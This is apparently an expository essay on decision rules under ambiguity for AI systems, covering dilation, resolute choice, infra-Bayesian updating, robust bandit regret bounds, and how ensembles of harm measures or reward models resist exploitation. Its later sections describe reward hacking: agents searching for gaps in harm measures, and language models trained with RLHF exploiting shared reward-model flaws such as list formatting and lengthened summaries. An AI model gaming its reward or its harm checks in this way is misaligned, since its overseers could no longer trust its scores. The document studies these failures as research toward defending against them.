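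Now suppose that each urn holds ten marbles, and that ten of the twenty are black, but nobody knows how they are divided. The chance of black is still exactly 0.5 before the agent learns which urn the coin picked. Once it learns this, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is. This widening is called dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when it happens, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that it conflicts with Good's result. A worst-case agent would take the bet before hearing about the urn, for an expected gain of 1, but refuse it afterward, because its expected value might then be −1. If the agent foresees this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told which urn was picked.

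Something similar can happen with interpretations of harm. Suppose a triage system has to act before one of two judges, chosen by a fair coin, rules on whether treatment without consent counts as harm. The system has been told that exactly one of the judges would say yes, but has no evidence about which. Treating the patient counts as 60 points of harm if the answer is yes and 0 if it's no, and waiting counts as 40 either way. Before the system is told who has the case, treating has an expected harm of exactly 30, so it treats. Once it is told, whichever judge it is, treating has a worst expected harm of 60, so it waits. It would therefore accept almost 10 extra points of harm to avoid hearing the name, and anyone who knows the name could charge it for keeping quiet. Bradley and Steele say of such cases that a sensible person would just ignore evidence that didn't help.

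This is strange because learning the name doesn't increase expected harm under any distribution in the system's credal set. Under a distribution on which the first judge would certainly say yes, for instance, the best plan is to wait if she has the case and treat if the other judge does, which gives an average harm of 20 instead of 30. Bradley and Steele compare a credal set to a committee. Each member would want the evidence if she were making the later decision herself. But the committee will make it, and if the members know that it follows its most pessimistic member, they will all vote against hearing the evidence.

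They conclude that agents should use a permissive rule instead of maxmin expected utility. They prove that such a rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows it. This may be enough for a theory of which choices are rational. It's less useful to someone building a triage system, which has to pick one option even when the rule allows several. If its designers break ties by choosing the option with the best worst case, the system may again pay to avoid free evidence.

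### Looking ahead or keeping to a plan

The system in the swap example lost money partly because it didn't foresee its second trade. Decision theorists call an agent's choices sophisticated if it first predicts what it will do at each later stage and then chooses the best option given those predictions. A triage system that chose this way would predict that it will swap back if the board excludes interpretation 3, and would refuse the first trade. This prevents the sure loss but leaves the system with a bet it values at $30 when it would rather have one worth $60. It would pay up to $21 on top of the first fee for a way to stop itself from swapping back.

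Bradley and Steele compare this kind of foresight to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what the sirens' song would make him do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the comparison with temptation fails. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes is coping with a craving she can't reason away, but people build decision models to help them think and can change a model if they dislike its results. Siniscalchi replies that he can't see how to draw a useful line between the craving and the preference for swapping back. That may be fair for a person, but a machine's designers can change its rule.

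An agent can also choose the best plan at the outset and keep to it, which is called resolute choice. The triage system would swap once and refuse to swap back, for a worst expected value of $51 after the fee. The trader would collect only one fee, for a trade that the system still rates as worth making.

Elga argues against this with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has turned down bet A and is now offered bet B. In the other, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Accepting B has the same consequences in both, and her beliefs are the same, so rationality can't require her to accept it in one and not the other. Elga thinks that if Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the idea that each rejection is rational but the sequence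 of both isn't.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that keeping to the plan can make an agent sensitive to sunk costs. Their urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. An agent can pay a fee to receive $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent can bet on red or black for another $10, whether or not it paid the fee. If the fee is $3, the plan with the best worst case is to pay and then bet on red. If the fee is above $3.33, that plan is to keep the money and bet on black. In both cases, the agent knows the same things about the ball and faces the same prizes when it bets, and the only difference is the money it has already spent or saved.

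Hanany and Klibanoff propose an update rule that makes the agent's beliefs support the plan the agent chose. With the $3 fee, the rule discards every distribution that gives red a probability below 1/6, because those would make the agent abandon its bet on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the same news then leads to different beliefs depending on whether the agent paid the fee. Siniscalchi also has misgivings about such rules, but points out that they are designed to have this effect.

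These objections seem weaker for a triage system than for Sally. Its designers choose its policy before any patient arrives, and at that point the resolute policy has the better worst case by their own standards. It isn't obvious that they should care whether the policy would look attractive halfway through. The bigger difficulty is practical, because a resolute agent has to plan for every branch in advance. A Bayesian can wait and work out the best act for the case that arises, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein note may be exponentially less work. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to provide the benefits of a plan through an update that keeps information about the excluded branches.

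### Beliefs that fit the order of the news

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep both the worst-case rule and dynamic consistency by restricting the credal set. They show that when payoffs arrive at the end, an agent that uses maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the first piece of news with any other members' probabilities for what follows always gives a distribution in the set.

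The triage system's set of distributions fails this test. Across the set, the probability that the board excludes interpretation 3 ranges from 1/3 to 1. If the board does exclude it, the probability of interpretation 1 also ranges from 1/3 to 1. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives interpretation 1 an overall probability of 1/9, but its probability is 1/3 in every distribution in the set.

The natural fix is to add all the missing combinations. The credence in interpretation 1 then ranges from 1/9 to 1, so the worst-case chance of winning the bet on "2 or 3" falls from 2/3 to 0, while for the bet on "1 or 3" it stays at 1/3. The system now prefers the bet it started with and refuses the trade. But it had to discard the only information it had about the odds, and it no longer makes the choice that most of Ellsberg's subjects made. Epstein and Schneider get the same reversal in their version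 of the urn, and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

They think it is natural in many others, where people form beliefs one step at a time. For example, someone might believe that a quantity will go up or down by 1 each day, and that the chance of it going up is always between 40% and 60%. Any such set of step-by-step beliefs produces a rectangular set.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which news arrives. If the board were first going to announce whether it had chosen interpretation 1, the triage system's original set would already be rectangular. Designers using this approach therefore need to know what the system will learn and when, and an opponent who can change the order of the news can bring the problem back. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't stop applying whenever information arrives in an inconvenient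 form.

The pure worst-case rule avoids this difficulty because its set contains every distribution, and therefore every combination. An option's worst result overall is the worst of its worst results in the separate branches, so learning which branch is the real one can't lead the agent into a sure loss of this kind. The averaging rule is also safe, because its set contains only one distribution. A trader can exploit the rules in between, which use some information about the credences without treating them as exact, if the set doesn't suit the order in which news arrives.

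### Slow learning

Imprecise credences can also hurt an agent that nobody is trying to exploit. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, study what they call the ambiguity dilemma. A wide credal set may represent ignorance better than a single distribution, but it can lead to worse decisions because it takes longer to narrow.

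In simulations by Radzvilas and colleagues, players watch tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After every four tosses, they can abstain or bet on heads or tails at a randomly generated price, and then they see the fifth toss. Each test consists of 1,000 such games, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for each of five biases, from 0.1 to 0.9. The benchmark player starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. The other players start with sets of priors and use various decision rules, including maximin.

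The benchmark player did best. It always found a bet worth making, while the maximin player abstained in about 77 of the 1,000 games whatever the bias. The benchmark player also had net losses least often, so the other players' caution didn't make them better at avoiding losses. Switching to Dempster–Shafer theory, a different way of combining evidence that can give tighter ranges, reduced the maximin player's abstentions only to about 76.

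The arithmetic of updating explains the slow learning. In these models, a prior has two parameters, a and b, which work like heads and tails that the player has already seen. After k heads in T tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(a + k) / (a + b + T).

The flat prior has a = b = 1, so three heads in four tosses raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. Suppose a wide set of priors includes one with a = 1 and b = 19 and another with a = 19 and b = 1. Its estimates range from 0.05 to 0.95 before any tosses, and still range from 0.17 to 0.92 after the same four tosses. Even after 75 heads in 100 tosses, they range from 0.63 to 0.78, while the flat prior's estimate is about 0.75.

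The game suits the flat prior, since the five biases are spread evenly around 0.5 and nobody is manipulating the coin. Radzvilas and colleagues don't present the results as a general verdict on the two approaches. The results also depend on the players seeing how every toss lands. A triage system gets similar feedback about whether patients recover, and perhaps about how a board rules on past cases, so a needlessly wide credal set could lead to worse decisions there. It gets no such feedback about which interpretation of harm is correct, so even an agent with a flat prior couldn't learn the answer.

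## What does infra-Bayesianism add to the worst-case rule?

A learner can only find an answer it considers possible. The flat-prior player in the coin simulations did well partly because the coin had a fixed bias, and every fixed bias was among the player's hypotheses. When the true environment isn't among the learner's hypotheses, the problem is non-realizable. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for such problems. It grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. It keeps the worst-case rule over credal sets, and adds a new way to update those sets and theorems about what an agent can learn.

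*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how the flat prior can fail. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, the flat-prior player gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. More data never fixes this, because no fixed bias describes the coin.

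Gelb argues that real environments are always non-realizable. An agent doesn't have enough computation to exactly model a world that contains itself and others just as complex. A commenter on Gelb's essay objects that learning doesn't always require simulation, since an agent can sometimes tell two intractable hypotheses apart with one well-chosen question. The reply is that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a set of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

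### The predictor's bets

In Gelb's main example, a predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks an agent one of them, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, values a bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows the answers to both questions and can predict how Bob would answer each. Bob has a 1/4 chance of being right on both, and otherwise Omega can ask one he gets wrong. If Omega does so, Bob's expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475.

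Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set containing every way that Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Whatever bets she plans, some distribution in the set has Omega asking the question she would get wrong. Betting has a worst expected payoff of −$0.475 and declining has a payoff of 0, so she declines. (Gelb calls Bob's loss a sure loss. That is a little strong for a single round, which Bob wins a quarter of the time, but over many rounds he is almost certain to lose.)

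According to Gelb, a Bayesian like Bob who understands Omega can decline too, but only by giving up the normal assumption that his bet doesn't influence the true answer. Once he has heard the question, he has some credence q that the answer is yes. Either q or 1 − q is at least 1/2, so at least one of the two bets looks worth $0.05 or more. To decline, he would have to believe that whichever answer he bets on will probably be wrong.

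This works against a Bob who decides after hearing the question. If he chooses a policy beforehand, he can reason, without any strange causation, that always saying yes will lead Omega to ask a question whose answer is no. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that chooses policies this way on Newcomb's problem. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no ambiguity to be cautious about, and an averaging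 agent that evaluates whole policies would do equally well.

The short hypothesis "Omega asks whatever I'll get wrong" is enough to make Bob decline. He doesn't need a perfect model of Omega, and he can't have one, because Omega has a perfect model of him and he would then contain a perfect model of himself. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't have to guess how Omega chooses the question. But with this credal set she also declines when someone harmless picks the question at random, and gives up an expected $0.05 each time.

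She could do better by choosing between yes and no with a coin flip that Omega can't predict. She would then be right half the time under every distribution in her set, so even her worst expected payoff would be $0.05. Randomising protected the triage system in the same way against an opponent who knows its rule.

### An update that remembers what it ruled out

The more distinctive part of infra-Bayesianism is its update rule. The triage system in the last section lost money because it swapped one bet for another, then paid to swap back after the board excluded an interpretation of harm. The infra-Bayesian update prevents the second swap.

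The basic object is an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), which Aryal and colleagues define for finite problems as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. If f is the payoff from each history, the a-measure values it at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions. The value of an option is its lower expectation, the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

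When the agent observes something, each a-measure changes in two ways:

- μ keeps only the histories that fit the observation, and the agent doesn't scale their probabilities back up to 1;
- b increases by λ times the payoff that μ expected from the excluded histories, counting each history's payoff in proportion to its probability.

The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect how it ranks its options, because the adjustment is the same for all of them.

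In the swap example, interpretation 1 has a credence of 1/3, and interpretations 2 and 3 share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. Interpretation 3 has probability t, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the $90 prize counts as 1. Both bets pay if the board chooses interpretation 3, so once the board excludes it, each a-measure gets an offset of t.

| Bet | Value from interpretations 1 and 2 | Offset | Total | Lowest total |
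|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 3" | 2/3 − t | t | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "1 or 3" | 1/3 | t | 1/3 + t | 1/3 |

These values, $60 and $30, are the same as before the announcement, so the system has no reason to swap back. (The final rescaling happens to change nothing here.) The distribution under which the new bet looked worthless after ordinary updating now has an offset of 2/3, which accounts for the expected prize from interpretation 3.

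The update also handles the example of the two judges, where the system would have given something up to avoid learning which of them had the case. After the system learns the judge's name, treating the patient still has a worst expected harm of 30, while waiting has a worst expected harm of 50 once the offset for the other judge's branch is included. So the system treats her, as it had planned.

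This approach gives up some of what the last sections called consequentialism, because the offset depends on payoffs that are no longer possible. Suppose that neither bet had paid anything on interpretation 3. The offsets would then be 0, the bet on interpretation 1 would be worth 1/3, and the bet on interpretation 2 would be worth 0 at worst, so the system would prefer the bet on interpretation 1. In both versions the system has heard the same news and has the same prizes left to win, but it makes opposite choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about Hanany and Klibanoff's update rule, that the same news leads to different beliefs, seems to apply here too.

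As with resolute choice, the complaint seems weaker against a system whose designers want it to carry out their plan. The update is more practical than storing the plan because each a-measure summarises all the excluded branches in one number. The agent still has to calculate that number, which requires knowing what it would have done in those branches. Aryal and colleagues keep the work manageable by storing only the corners of the set. The first stage of the update is linear, so it never creates new corners.

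### Averaging some doubts and guarding against others

Infra-Bayesianism has two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and averages their values. A Knightian mixture puts all their a-measures into one set without weights, so each option gets its value from the hypothesis that is worst for it. An agent can nest the two, for instance by averaging over several hypotheses that each contain a Knightian mixture. An agent that uses only classical mixtures of ordinary probability distributions is a Bayesian.

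Here is what this means for the triage table, treating each interpretation of harm as a hypothesis.

| How the system combines the interpretations | A: full treatment | B: wait | C: partial treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical mixture with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 15 | 27 | 22 | A |
| Knightian mixture of all three | 90 | 30 | 45 | B |
| 0.6 on worse-off, and 0.4 on a Knightian mixture of the other two | 36 | 30 | 24 | C |

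The last row describes a system that has a definite credence of 0.6 in the worse-off interpretation but no definite split for the remaining 0.4. For partial treatment, the calculation is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 45 = 24.

For a single decision, this adds nothing to maxmin expected utility, since every row corresponds to a credal set. ε-contamination is also a nested mixture, with weight 1 − ε on the original average and ε on a Knightian mixture of everything. But the notation shows that the designers have to decide which of the system's doubts should get weights, and that this decision alone can lead to any of the three options.

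Infra-Bayesianism also helps with the common complaint that the worst case is usually absurd. A meteor might hit the hospital in the next minute, and a worst-case agent would seem to have to plan for that. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. Some hypotheses put a low upper limit on the chance of such a disaster, and the agent can learn that one of these holds and plan accordingly. It ends up assuming the worst only about what it cannot learn.

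A hypothesis on which everyone is doomed also has no effect on the choice. Suppose the triage system gives a weight of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike whatever the system does, for a harm of 100. This adds 5 points to every option and leaves their order unchanged. In a Knightian mixture, the same hypothesis would give every option a score of 100, and the system would have no basis for choosing. Weighting the hypotheses only keeps the order unchanged for disasters that don't depend on the system's choice. If, under the hypothesis, the meteor strikes only when the system treats the patient, the system's only protection is the hypothesis's low weight.

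### What changes when the dispute is about harm

Applying infra-Bayesianism to interpretations of harm extends the theory, because its agents are uncertain about their environment but know their loss function, which specifies how bad each outcome is.

Kosoy gives a medical example that shows the difference. Each month, a doctor sets the doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms. The chance of the first symptom depends on the doses and on a fixed trait of the patient, which the doctor can gradually learn. Nobody understands what causes the second, so the doctor assumes the worst about it. The chance of the third depends on the doses, on similar traits, and on which of the other symptoms are present. A known function scores every combination of doses and symptoms, whereas in the triage example the scoring function is in dispute.

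To fit the dispute into the theory, the designers have to treat the correct interpretation as if it were a fact about the world that the agent can't see, and let the loss depend on that fact. The swap example worked because a board was going to rule on the interpretation. If no board ever rules, the update still keeps the system's choices consistent with its plan, but the system gets no evidence about which interpretation is correct. The theory's guarantees about learning don't help either, because they assume that the agent sees the outcome of each choice and can work out its reward.

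This makes it harder to choose between the two kinds of mixture. If an agent should assume the worst about whatever it can't learn, the interpretations of harm seem well suited to a Knightian mixture, and the system waits. The result is the pure worst-case rule again, which is sensitive to far-fetched interpretations.

If the designers use a classical mixture instead, they need to give each interpretation a weight. For hypotheses about the environment, Kosoy suggests starting from a prior that favours simple ones and then replacing each with a vaguer version that the agent can handle. It is sensible to favour simple hypotheses about how the world works, but much less obviously sensible to favour simple interpretations of harm. The consent interpretation is probably the simplest of the three, since it only requires checking whether the patient said yes, but hardly anyone would give it more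 weight for that reason.

The designers could also define each outcome's loss as its highest harm score under any interpretation. The loss function would then be known, as the theory requires, but the designers would have settled the dispute themselves by applying the worst-case rule before the agent learned anything.

### An experiment with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the 0.7 arm occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

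The infra-Bayesian agent used a classical mixture over which arm was which and a Knightian mixture over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents used a classical mixture for both. Regret here means the expected shortfall compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world. The rows below show the agents that always chose the arm that looked best at the time.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
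|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a terrible prior, and exactly as well as one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each time, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times, and the agent hardly ever chose the better arm.

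The Bayesian in the experiment gives a credence of 1% to something that is 99% likely, which is a very bad error, and the experiment includes no Bayesian whose prior is only moderately wrong. Judging by the regret figures, each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world seems to lose 9.6 in expectation. If so, a Bayesian who knows which arm has the higher reward should avoid the trapped arm whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%, because the expected loss of 9.6 in a risky world then outweighs the expected gain of 0.4 in a safe one. A designer who had no idea about the risk and put it at 50% would presumably have got the same cautious behaviour by averaging. The experiment is good evidence that the method does what it should, but weaker evidence that anyone needs it when the possible loss is this large.

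Another of their tests has a similar weakness. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It beats Bayesians who are certain of the wrong probabilities, but a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the second arm too, as Aryal and colleagues say.

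### How fast a worst-case agent can learn

The theoretical results are more general. In Kosoy's version of the bandit problem, which later papers call robust bandits, a hypothesis gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. Each round, nature can pick any distribution from the set for the chosen arm, and may take everything that has happened so far into account. If V* is the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

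T × V* − (expected total reward).

This standard is lenient because an agent that gets exactly the guaranteed amount has no regret, even if the environment was favorable and another arm would have given a much higher reward. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, have a good reason for using it. If they compared the agent with the best action in hindsight, any learner's regret would grow exponentially with the number of steps in some multi-step problems.

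The standard is also stricter than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. When a harmless person picks the questions at random, "Omega may ask anything" and the more precise "the questions are random" are both true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis does about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. If Ingrid had both hypotheses and could play for many rounds, she could try some bets, keep betting if she won about half of them, and stop if she kept losing. She would then lose little to Omega and still profit from harmless questioners.

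Kosoy proved that when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure, an agent can keep its regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, this bound grows about tenfold, so the bound on regret per round falls about tenfold. The bound also grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy improved this to linear growth and extended the theory to agents that move between states. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most about √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3.

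These results show that learning succeeds given enough rounds, but not that a computer could carry it out in reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an algorithm that can do so in one case. In this case, the possible arms form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome.

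1. It keeps a region containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that nature has shown it can produce.
2. It plays the arm with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes outside the region so that it counts them as unlikely without ignoring them.
3. If the average outcome strays too far outside the region, it enlarges the region and chooses again.

The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. The agent may never learn the true hypothesis, because some behaviour that the hypothesis allows may never occur, but this doesn't matter because behaviour that never occurs can't hurt the agent.

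Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning is hard even though an agent that knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best arm. A system that only chooses between treating, waiting and partial treatment avoids these difficulties because a standard algorithm handles any short list of arms, but a system that sets the doses of several drugs might face them.

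### Does learning favour the worst-case rule?

Kosoy also uses learning to argue for the worst-case rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about an agent's preferences. Kosoy instead asks which rules an agent could learn to follow well. A rule is learnable for a set of hypotheses if some agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can eventually do almost as well, by the rule's own standard, as an agent that does know.

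The worst-case rule passes this test for some natural sets of hypotheses, such as those where the agent can always return to any situation it has left. It also guarantees that whenever the true environment fits one of the hypotheses, the agent eventually gets at least the reward that hypothesis implies, whereas best-case reasoning provides no similar guarantee.

The worst-case rule isn't the only learnable rule, though. A fixed weighted average of the best and worst cases is learnable too, and so, it seems, is any rule that always counts extra possibilities as an improvement. Kosoy finds rules of this last kind uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature is on the agent's side. Whether there are other learnable rules is an open question. The condition about getting back to earlier situations is a serious restriction in a hospital, where some mistakes are permanent.

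Kosoy reports that an agent can't in general learn to follow a rule that finds the worst case separately for two reward functions and then adds the results. A triage system would be using such a rule if it worked out the worst expected harm under each interpretation of "harm" and averaged those figures. It avoids the problem if it first averages the harm scores across interpretations and then looks for the worst environment, because it then has only one loss function.

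The order of averaging and taking the worst case can make a large difference. Suppose "harm" has two equally weighted interpretations and there are two possible environments. In one environment, treating the patient has a harm of 0 on the first interpretation and 60 on the second, and in the other these values are reversed. If the system averages over interpretations first, treating has a harm of 30 in both environments, so its worst case is 30. If it first finds the worst environment for each interpretation, treating has a harm of 60 on both, so the average is 60.

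## Which rule holds up when the agent searches for gaps in its harm measures?

So far the triage system has had three or four options, and we have treated its harm scores as accurate under each interpretation. An agent that writes its own plans may compare thousands of options, using measures that are sometimes inaccurate. A long search then makes it more likely to choose a harmful option, because the options that look least harmful include those whose harm the measures have missed.

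### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 options all have a true harm of 50, and a measure scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 25 on average. With 10,000 options, it will be about 11. The agent would then choose the option with that score over one whose harm is 20 and measured correctly, and so do 30 points more harm than it had to. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even if the measure is right on average about every option.

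Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give an upper limit on the effect. The error in the winner's favour can't be larger than the largest such error among all the candidates. For K candidates whose errors have variance v and no heavy tails, the expected value of that largest error is at most √(2v log K). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 40%.

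Machine learning adds a more systematic version of this problem. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scored well, so if a measure has a consistent flaw, the model can learn to exploit it every time. A lot of reward hacking happens this way.

An averaging agent can guard against errors in its harm scores by correcting the scores before it chooses. Suppose true harms vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate for an option that scores 20 is then 35, halfway back to the average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the best estimate is 44. If the agent corrects every score this way, the true harm of the option it chooses won't on average exceed its estimate, however many options it compares.

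So the curse is an objection to taking scores at face value, not to averaging itself. But the correction only works if the agent knows how large the errors are for the options it finds, and a long search tends to find options unlike any that people have tested the measure on. The worst-case rule doesn't require knowing the size of the errors, but it does require at least one measure that gets the option right.

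### Five measures of harm

Suppose an agent has five measures of harm. When an act is harmful, each measure has a 0.2 probability of missing the harm and scoring the act 0. Otherwise, it scores the act 100. The measures err independently, and the agent blocks any act with a combined score above 25.

Under the worst-case rule, the combined score is the highest of the five, so a harmful act passes only if every measure misses it. The probability of that is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000. Under the averaging rule with equal weights, a single score of 100 adds only 20 to the mean, so a harmful act also passes if exactly one measure catches it. This adds a probability of 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064, for a total of about 67 in 10,000.

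Now suppose all five measures miss the same 1% of 10,000 harmful acts. Both rules let those 100 acts pass. Of the other 9,900, about 3 pass under the worst-case rule and about 67 under the average rule.

| | Worst-case rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts that pass, out of 10,000 | 3 | 67 |
| Average number of random tries to find one | 3,125 | 149 |
| Harmful acts that pass if there is a shared blind spot | 103 | 167 |
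| Average number of random tries to find one | 97 | 60 |
| Harmless acts blocked, if each measure wrongly flags 10% | 41% | 8% |

One gap may be enough for a searching agent, so the relevant measure is how many tries it needs to find one. The worst-case rule makes the search 21 times as long if the errors are independent, but only 1.6 times as long with the blind spot.

The last row shows that the worst-case rule also blocks more harmless acts. It allows a harmless act only if none of the five measures flags it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The averaging rule blocks a harmless act only if at least two measures flag it. In a hospital, many of the harmless acts blocked will be treatments that somebody needs.

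The choice of threshold explains much of this difference. If the averaging agent blocked everything above 15 instead of 25, one flag would be enough and the two rules would block the same acts. The results in this example depend on how many measures must flag an act before the agent blocks it. If three must, about 579 harmful acts pass and the agent blocks fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

Adding measures also affects the rules differently. With ten independent measures and a threshold of 25, averaging lets through less than one harmful act in 10,000 and blocks 7% of harmless acts, which is better on both counts than the worst-case rule with five measures. With ten, the worst-case rule lets through almost no harmful acts but blocks 65% of harmless ones. However, if all the measures have the same blind spot, at least 100 harmful acts pass under either rule, no matter how many measures there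 are.

### Do real measures fail independently?

The best evidence comes from reward models. Developers use these to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and then predicts how good a new answer is. Since higher scores are better, the worst-case rule for an ensemble (a group of reward models) uses the lowest score that any member gives. A third option is to penalise disagreement by using

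mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where someone has to choose λ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026) show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula with an exponential penalty for uncertain rewards. They think the worst-case rule suits cases where the reward model might be arbitrarily wrong. They also point out that the variance penalty can be more pessimistic than the worst-case rule. For example, if nine members score an answer 10 and one scores it 0, the mean and the variance are both 9. With λ = 2, the answer gets 9 − 2 × 9 = −9, although the lowest score any member gave it was 0.

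Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for much smaller reward models. Each ensemble combined five of these smaller models, trained on the same data from different random seeds. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble picked one.

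With accurate labels, none of the three rules began picking worse answers as the number of answers grew. Coste and colleagues then made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these labels, mean scoring eventually picked worse answers as the number of answers grew, but the other two rules did not.

They also trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for straying from the original model eliminated it. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore seems to have pushed the model towards answers that only some members overrated, and the more cautious rules can close that kind of gap.

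*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on real data for three tasks, with less encouraging results. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The more cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean on one summarisation task with smaller reward models, perhaps because those models' scores were noisier.

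How the reward models in an ensemble differed seems to have mattered more than how Eisenstein and colleagues combined the models' scores. They built some ensembles from five separately pretrained models, and others by fine-tuning a single pretrained model five times. On the summarisation task, they used the ensembles to pick the best of many summaries. The picks beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble's models were pretrained separately and 87.3% when they shared a pretrained model, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model.

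Even the separately pretrained members shared some flaws. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length and increased copying from the source, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores would have prevented them.

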